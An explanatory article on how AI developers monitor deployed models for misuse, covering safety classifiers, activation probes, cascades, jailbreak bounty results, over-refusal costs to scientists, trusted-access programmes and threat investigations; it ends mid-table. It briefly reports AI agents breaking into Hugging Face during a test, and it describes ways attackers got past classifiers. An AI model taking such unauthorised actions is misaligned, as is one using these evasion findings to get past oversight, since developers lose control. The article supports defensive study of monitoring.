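# How AI developers monitor deployed models to block misuse and document it

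## What is deployment monitoring, and what is it for?

Deployment monitoring means watching how people use an AI model after its developer has made it available to customers. Customers of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use the models over the internet, so each request and reply passes through systems that the company can inspect. Both companies publish a usage policy that sets out what customers may not do with the models. They monitor for misuse, which is use by a person or group that breaks this policy. Enforcement is the developer's response to misuse, from refusing a single request to banning the account.

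Developers also use monitoring to document misuse. Since 2024 they have published threat reports describing misuse that they found and acted on, including misuse by criminals, propagandists and state agencies. Outsiders cannot read users' conversations with the models, so much of what they know about malicious use of AI comes from these reports.

Misuse is something a person does with a model, but models can also take unauthorised actions on their own. According to an August 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also distinguishes misuse from "autonomous misbehavior". Stored records of activity can help with both problems, but the remedies differ, because banning a customer does not fix a model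 that misbehaves on its own.

### From a request to a public report

In a hypothetical case, a man with an ordinary chat account asks for an email that looks like a notice from a regional bank and tells the reader to confirm a password.

The first barrier is the model's training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's Safeguards team, which writes the usage policy, works with the engineers who train the model so that Claude learns to decline requests for fraudulent content or malicious code. Here the model declines the man's first request. He tries again and says that he runs staff training at the bank and needs a realistic example. That makes the request dual use, meaning that the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Companies do send fake scam emails to their own employees as an exercise, but a thief could use the same text. This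 time the model writes the email.

Classifiers are automated systems that check the exchange as it happens, scoring a request, a reply or a whole conversation for a prohibited kind of content. Anthropic builds its classifiers mostly from Claude models and can run several at once, each for a different harm. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) instead of the text. When a score is high, Anthropic can steer the reply somewhere harmless by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. If the bank email gets a middling score, it goes through and the classifier flags it.

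A flag is a signal that something may break the policy, and it is a long way from a finding that something does. Two quantities explain why. The base rate is the share of all traffic that really is misuse, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier wrongly flags. Say that 100 requests in a million are misuse, and that a classifier catches every one of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It then raises about 10,100 flags, of which 100 are right. (These figures are made up, but any developer looking for rare behaviour in a very large stream faces some version of them.)

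So a later review has to sort the flags. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action, with human reviewers handling edge cases and auditing the automated systems. For risky uses such as hacking, Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. Reviewed this way, the man with the bank email is found to have asked for four hundred versions in nine days, in the names of six banks, whereas a single email would not have been enough to establish misuse.

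Anthropic may now warn the user or close the account, and most cases go no further. Between July and December 2024, the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

A few cases go on to investigators. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists their steps as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. In the invented case, an investigator notices that the man once pasted in a web address that a security firm had already listed as a scam site. Such an address is an indicator, a technical trace that lets others recognise the same actor. The investigator searches for it and finds two more accounts. Whoever runs the accounts is a threat actor, the field's term for any person or group that carries out malicious activity, whether criminal, commercial or state-backed. Attribution means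 judging who that is, with a stated level of confidence. Anthropic promises an attribution only "where the evidence allows", and it gives the groups it tracks its own numbered labels.

The team then bans all three accounts, shares its findings with the people who maintain the classifiers, perhaps alerts the banks, and may write up the case. A full write-up would describe the scheme, its scale and the company's response. It might also estimate uplift, how much more harm the actor could do with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

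### What blocking and documenting each need

Blocking and documenting misuse draw on the same conversations but have different requirements. A developer has to block misuse within moments and across an enormous volume of text. Anthropic says its classifiers process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The developer also has to limit how much computing the checks use and how many harmless users they obstruct. It can stop the bank email without knowing who the man is, because a classifier score above a threshold is enough. It could delete the conversation a second later without weakening that particular block.

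Documenting misuse requires keeping the conversation, because someone has to read it, connect it with other accounts and compare it with outside evidence. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, in which the operators used ChatGPT to polish their own work reports. The drafts revealed their precautions against discovery, which a classifier score could not have shown. Measuring how common such operations are also requires a count of cases relative to total use.

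The two aims can also conflict over when to block a user. A developer that blocks at the first sign of misuse learns that the user tried something, but little about what he would have done next. Waiting lets the developer gather more evidence, but the user may harm people in the meantime.

Blocking misuse and documenting it can also support each other. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and staff wrote a summary of each. Anthropic then updated its classifiers and widened its probes to cover the high-risk behaviour the analysis revealed, and it published what it had learned about the actors. The same records could serve both purposes because Anthropic had kept enough of the conversations to summarise them.

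### What a developer can see

How much data a developer keeps depends on how the customer reaches the model. The developer sees the most through a consumer app, where it runs the account system and the interface as well as the model. Even with an app, records don't last forever. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its business versions of ChatGPT within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise. On the Enterprise version, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations that haven't been deleted.

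Many people use a model through another company's product, which sends their requests to the developer through an application programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company stores abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. The developer sees these requests as coming from the business customer's account, which may serve thousands of people it doesn't know. If the man with the bank email used a shop's chatbot, OpenAI would see the shop's account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* therefore advises business customers to give each of their users an ID, so that they can trace a violation to a person. Stolen credentials make it even harder to tell who is using a model. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes extortionists who used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks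 to attack other organisations. To a casual observer, this activity would have looked like the victim's own.

Selling models through cloud resellers adds another party to monitoring. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, told a customer in February 2025 that Azure kept prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse and that OpenAI had no access to them. Under that arrangement, the reseller does the monitoring. Anthropic takes the opposite approach with its strongest models. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention of 30 days for the Fable and Mythos lines from version 5 onwards, and the rule also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An Amazon notice quoted on Hacker Neus, a copy of a discussion forum, warned customers that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary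 once they opted in.

Some business customers, including banks and hospitals, have had the option of zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts or replies after processing them. Automated systems still check each interaction as it happens, so they can still block some misuse. But OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that these systems judge each interaction separately, while some serious risks are visible only across several. Whatever the customer's settings, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting. Consumers have never had the option of zero data retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

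Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes how the two companies split over data retention in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had introduced its 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June, arguing that the most sophisticated misuse runs across many sessions and accounts and that deleted data cannot be correlated. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored interactions. The customer holds either the storage or the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic soon announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. It can leave the logs in the customer's own cloud account and send flags to the customer's own reviewers. Until it is ready, eligible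 customers may use the Fable models with zero retention, though classifiers and enforcement still apply to all their traffic.

These designs look like a real improvement on checking each request alone for blocking misuse, though they are too new for anyone to have shown how well they work. They are much less useful for documenting it. An alert that gives a category and a severity can justify a ban, but it doesn't contain enough detail for a threat report. The customer keeps the details and can share them with OpenAI to appeal or to support an investigation, but may well prefer to keep a breach quiet. OpenAI can still keep flagged content from certain models and let staff read it if it judges this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks and tells the particular customer in advance.

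Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't monitor use on other people's machines or stop misuse there by closing an account. This also limits what monitoring the other routes can reveal, because an actor can split work between models, and a single developer may see only part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's tools, and warns that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation.

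### How the practice developed

OpenAI began letting outside developers use its API in June 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had focused its detection on risks such as political disinformation and malware, but then stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of generated text early on because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot study found that such caps had little effect on violations. The company said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, published in June 2022, asked developers in general to disclose what they learned about misuse.

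The first report on named state-linked users was OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published in February of that year. It announced that the company had closed accounts belonging to five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The leads came from outside the chat logs. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company's analysts were tracking more than 300 threat actors. They gathered data on activity from infrastructure they already knew those actors used and passed it to OpenAI. This helped because much of what the groups asked for was ordinary, such as translation, help with coding errors and research in public sources. A classifier would have had little evidence of misuse without knowing who had sent the requests. Neither company had yet seen a particularly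 novel attack that depended on AI.

Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that the company was the first AI laboratory to publish reports of this type. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) found that its services had not significantly enlarged the operators' audiences. Anthropic took a different approach in December 2024 with Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic so that staff can study use in aggregate without reading them. Clio can reveal common behaviour that a search for notable offenders would miss.

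The reports became regular in 2025, when Anthropic published in March, August and November. The August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), covered a large extortion scheme and a North Korean employment fraud. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covered a single operation, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI published further reports in February and June 2026.

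Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm, from hacking to weapons development. Anthropic cautions that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. OpenAI reported 40-odd networks over about twenty months, while Anthropic banned over a million accounts in six. The two figures come from different companies and count different things, but they give some idea of how little enforcement is described in public reports.

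## How do classifiers block prohibited requests as they arrive?

Developers train their models to decline prohibited requests, but people can often get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%.

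### How to build a classifier

Developers first write down the rules. Anthropic calls its list a constitution, and it covers both content to block and content to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a list about chemical weapons. Blocked content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The researchers found the list of allowed content essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

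A language model then writes the training examples, so the developer doesn't have to wait for real attempts. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one that Anthropic had trained to be useful but not to refuse. It wrote requests in every category of the constitution, and then replies to them. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless conversations from contractors. They then trained smaller language models on this large set of text to predict whether each item was labeled harmful or harmless.

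Anthropic's 2025 system had two such classifiers. The input classifier scored the user's request. The output classifier had a harder task because a chatbot shows its reply as it writes it. After each new token, it estimated the probability that the whole reply would be harmful, based on the part written so far. Over the first three-quarters of training, Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted from training on the score at each token to training on the highest score reached so far. This matched how the classifier was used, since a single high score ended the reply, and one mistaken high score was enough to cut off a long, harmless answer.

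The developer turns a classifier's score into a decision by setting a threshold. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless users. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

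When the score passes the threshold, the system can refuse the request before the model answers, or cut off a reply that has already begun. The cut-off has to be immediate. During Anthropic's tests, an error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, which made it seem that one participant had defeated the classifiers completely.

Claude Fable 5 uses a milder response, in which the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers whenever the cybersecurity or biology classifiers fire. According to the system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers triggered. This fallback still gives users an answer when the classifiers flag a harmless question, while limiting help with harmful requests to what Opus 4.8 would have given.

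### The first tests

Anthropic was most worried about universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a field. Someone without expertise who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that worked only once or twice would not help much.

To look for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means trying to break a system on its owner's behalf, and offered up to $15,000 for a success. Their task was to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. About 183 of them took an active part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

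However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version by expanding the list of allowed content, resetting the thresholds and using a smaller model for the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 4.4% success rate is for automated attempts to get this version to answer chemical-weapons questions, whereas people spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype.

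In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system held for five days, but over the last two days four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automated grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found. Both points seem fair for an untrained attacker, but an expert could judge many of the answers unaided. The contest also showed that a determined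 group could find a general way past the classifiers within a week.

### Reading the request and the reply together

The 2025 design scored requests and replies separately, so it could miss replies that look harmless alone and are recognisably harmful only when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It scores the request first, then keeps scoring the reply as it appears, taking the request into account.

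They compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier roughly halved the number per thousand attempts, but it cost 50% more to run than the old system because a larger model read every reply.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by using a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. The first classifier doesn't refuse anything itself, so flagging a harmless exchange uses extra compute but doesn't affect the user. The team could therefore make it very sensitive. It passed on about 10% of traffic, and the whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from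 switching the second classifier to a newer model, which by itself cut that classifier's compute to a third.

The last step was to use a probe as the cheap classifier. The main model has already computed its activations in order to write the reply, so a probe has very little left to do. In its simplest form, it calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

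Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger it. They also gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Without the weighting, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings too.

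In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
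| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues present convincing evidence that their classifiers need much less computation. Their evidence on wrongful refusals is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. They compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported a year earlier, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Their two intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

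The security result is based on very few vulnerabilities. Participants found one in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate. That is encouraging but could be partly luck. The team also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one for the two-classifier cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

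Attackers who get past a classifier by hiding what they are doing may also get worse help from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested how two evasion techniques affected Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that some techniques reduce accuracy much less than others.

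### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). In cybersecurity, harmful requests look a lot like ordinary work. The probes scored only the request. Their error rate was comparable to that of a language model used as the classifier, and they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

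Very long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, enough for several whole programs. A simple probe averages its scores over the entire prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result, and it missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, and it missed only 3%. Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long prompt has many more chances to produce one. One design that looked for the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the attacks in long prompts but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

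Google's cascade uses two thresholds. If the probe's score is very low, the request goes through, and if it is very high, the system treats the request as an attack. A language model decides only the cases in between. When the cascade consulted the language model about 8% of the time, it had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

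The team chose its thresholds by giving each kind of error a weight: 50 for wrongly flagging an ordinary request, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for wrongly flagging a harmless question about security. Because real attacks are very rare, the team wanted almost no false alarms among ordinary users. It accepted more of them for harmless requests that resemble attacks, which researchers call hard negatives, writing that "occasionally classifying hard negatives as malicious is acceptable".

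In line with the weights, the preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of short, harmless security questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14% of the security questions.

Google has since put probes for cyber misuse into versions of Gemini that the public uses. But Kramár and colleagues report that when another model rewrote attacks to disguise them, 42% got past the preferred probe and 21% got past Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

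### Why most flags are wrong

When misuse is rare, most flags are wrong even at a false-positive rate much lower than the 1% in the earlier example. Suppose a hypothetical developer handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are misuse. Its classifier catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The classifier therefore flags 95 cases of misuse and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right.

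The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate, c is the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f is the false-positive rate. When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on how b compares with f. In this example, the false-positive rate is 100 times the base rate, so even a classifier that caught all 100 cases would still be wrong about 99% of the time.

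A second check makes the flags much more reliable. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the flags are now correct. But the system also misses 14 or 15 cases of misuse instead of 5.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently, and they often won't. If the first classifier flags a virologist's question because it mentions a dangerous virus, the second will probably flag it for the same reason. If the second check kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 1,000 false flags would remain, and only 8% of the remaining flags would be right.

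Developers can reduce this problem by combining different kinds of classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier agreed less closely than those of two language-model classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked so well. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is good evidence that the two kinds of classifier miss different attacks, but weaker evidence that they wrongly flag different harmless users.

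How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what the developer does with it. If 46% of flags are right, handing flagged conversations to a weaker model seems reasonable, since harmless users lose little. At that accuracy, banning every flagged account would punish more innocent people than guilty ones. A raw count of flags also includes the false ones, so it is a poor guide to how common misuse is.

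### Which subjects the classifiers cover

In 2026, developers concentrated their strictest classifiers on cybersecurity and biology, and gave more capable models stronger classifiers. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5, so it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The classifiers on Opus 4.7 blocked prohibited or high-risk cyber requests as they arrived, according to the technology site AllThings.How.

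Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Only approved organisations can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow work in those fields.

Developers can set classifiers to block one kind of request while allowing a closely related one. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that any user may ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block requests to look for them in compiled binaries, the form in which companies usually distribute software. People defending their own software normally have the source code, while an attacker often has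 only the binary. This makes the distinction a sensible proxy for intent, but it also blocks defenders who have to examine the binary of someone else's product.

OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model with classifiers and with detection that runs after the conversation. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse. Its biology safeguard is also a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether the content relates to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the content that does. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a topic.

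### The cost to biologists and security researchers

An average refusal rate can be low even when one group of users is refused often. If a system refused 0.05% of all requests, and every refusal fell on specialists who send 1% of the traffic, those specialists would have 5% of their requests refused, a hundred times the average. Real refusals are not that concentrated, but published tests suggest that they are uneven. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

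Security researchers have the same problem. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. To find out whether a flaw in their company's software is dangerous, a defender may need to show that someone can exploit it, and may ask a model for help in the same words an attacker would use.

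Biologists disagree partly about who should decide which research is too dangerous. The argument sharpened after Anthropic's September 2026 report described biology cases that triggered its classifiers. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, who writes regularly on risky virology, discusses a professor who told *Science* he worried that companies could judge a line of research dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson has little sympathy. He points out that the users in those cases had hidden their identities and tried to get around the safeguards, which he doesn't consider the behaviour of conscientious researchers. This is a strong point about those users, but it doesn't answer the professor's more general worry, which applies equally to scientists who give their names.

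Developers have responded partly by making the classifiers more precise. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, reports that the model's classifiers triggered 85% less often than Fable 5's. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic also says the protection is just as strong, as Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. The company made these measurements itself and decided which requests were legitimate. Fable 5.2 still blocks most cybersecurity tasks.

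The developers' other response is to check who the user is. Under OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, users who verify themselves as defenders get fewer refusals on defensive work. At launch, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards might hinder legitimate security work while it adjusted the classifiers. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was extending access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

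By August, there were two levels of access. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, most defenders should start with Daybreak Blue, which offers the company's general models with safeguards adapted to authorised defensive work. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that the higher level, Daybreak Red, includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find previously unknown vulnerabilities and which OpenAI designed to refuse fewer dual-use requests.

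Anthropic began more cautiously than OpenAI, deciding to limit Mythos to 11 organisations a week before OpenAI's April expansion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. Anthropic has since widened access through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. In November it said it had recently expanded both, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). In biology, Google DeepMind plans to look at offering trusted access to Gemini through a new British government laboratory, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports.

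Trusted access can help when an attacker and a defender send the same words. No amount of training on those words will separate the two, but information about the sender might. It works best for people whose employer can vouch for them. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to qualify, and those who don't qualify will still face wrongful refusals. Approved accounts are also more attractive to steal, because they face weaker classifiers than ordinary accounts. OpenAI still forbids approved users to create malware, steal data or test systems without permission, so it has to keep monitoring them after approval.

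## How does a flagged conversation become a ban and a published case?

Most flags are wrong, so a developer needs to check them before it closes accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the policy, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI uses people at this stage because an automated system may detect a worrying signal but miss what the user meant. For example, a thriller writer and someone planning an attack may both ask about a shooting.

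Anthropic leaves more of this sorting to automatic rules, but both companies also look beyond the single conversation.

### Misuse that single requests don't reveal

Much of the work behind a crime is office work that honest companies also ask for help with. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam whose operators very likely worked in Cambodia. They asked ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, to help update a website and to analyse financial accounts. Other requests pointed more clearly to a scam. One user who wanted tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take in a final payment.

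Most users aren't so candid, and investigators have to combine weaker signals. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is a scammer, and that scammers are twice as likely as other users to ask for a certain kind of translation. One such request raises the chance that a user is a scammer to about 1 in 5,000. Ten signals of that strength multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which brings the chance to about 9%. If the user then pastes in a web address that is 100 times more common among scammers, the chance rises to about 91%. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the signals are independent. An honest translator would set off several of them at once.)

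Anthropic looks for patterns of this kind through hierarchical summarisation, which means summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries together to produce an overview. It introduced the method for computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by viewing the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Reviewers start from the overview and open individual interactions when they need to. A single click on an advertisement is normal, but if thousands of interactions consist of clicking on the same advertisements, somebody is probably faking traffic. If the individual summaries leave out a telling detail, the overview will lack it too.

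Sometimes even an account's whole history doesn't reveal misuse, because a group has divided its work among several accounts. The Cambodian scammers used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The chat accounts wrote advertisements for a dating service, and the API powered a chatbot that posed as the service's flirtatious receptionist. The API customer alone might have passed for a dating company. But staff used the connected chat accounts to discuss how much to extract from each victim, which showed that the chatbot was part of a scam.

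### From a ban to an investigation

Most cases end with action against the account. OpenAI considers the severity of the violation, any earlier violations and its legal obligations, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the company tries to detect attempts to open new ones.

Enforcement can be gradual, as in the steps OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for users who seek sexual material involving children, which its models already refuse to produce. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that ChatGPT will remove the conversation, lock the user out for 24 hours and direct them to specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the police.

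Anthropic's threat investigators take on a small number of cases, which can begin without a flag. Anthropic says leads come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available material. The company also accepts reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

An investigator can follow a lead from the accounts to the public internet and back. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts. The inquiry led to a self-described expert community that claimed to be in Israel, a website of copied academic work and a country ranking index that flattered Russia. The posts alone would have made the operation look much smaller and cruder than it was.

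Attribution comes next in Anthropic's sequence, and it usually relies on several clues that would be weak alone. OpenAI judged that a small set of accounts likely came from China because the users wrote in Chinese, worked mainly during mainland business hours and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They also drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong company but typed in simplified characters, which are standard on the mainland, rather than the traditional ones typically used in Hong Kong.

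Clues like these are better evidence of where someone works than of who employs them. OpenAI's February 2026 report places the romance scam "very likely" in Cambodia and links another account to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, which is a weaker claim than saying that Chinese police ran the account. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its September 2026 report, which describes its evidence on one group of hackers as consistent with public reporting that ties them to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group. That evidence includes an operator's language and online alias, and the group's methods and targets. A skilled impostor could imitate some of this, though probably not for months across more than 20 target organisations.

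Anthropic also warns that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable guide to who is responsible. Investigators used to take sophistication as a sign of a well-funded group, often a state, but AI now lets individuals run operations that once needed a skilled team.

After closing the accounts and updating its safeguards, Anthropic shares findings it considers relevant with governments and other companies. Sharing matters because each company sees a different part of an operation. In the Russian espionage case, Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude to build and run their tools. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had published its own account of how the hackers delivered malicious software. A third company can use shared indicators to search its own records for the same domains or files, even if it has never seen Anthropic's or Microsoft's evidence.

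OpenAI's process has much the same steps as Anthropic's. The main difference in their descriptions is that OpenAI says more about people who may be about to hurt someone, and it has a separate process for reporting them to the police.

### What the transparency figures count

In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. That is about 63,000 accounts a day, so people can't have closely examined more than a small share. The table shows the four half-years with available figures. Those for the second half of 2025 come from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article that quotes an earlier version of the Transparency Hub page.

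| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
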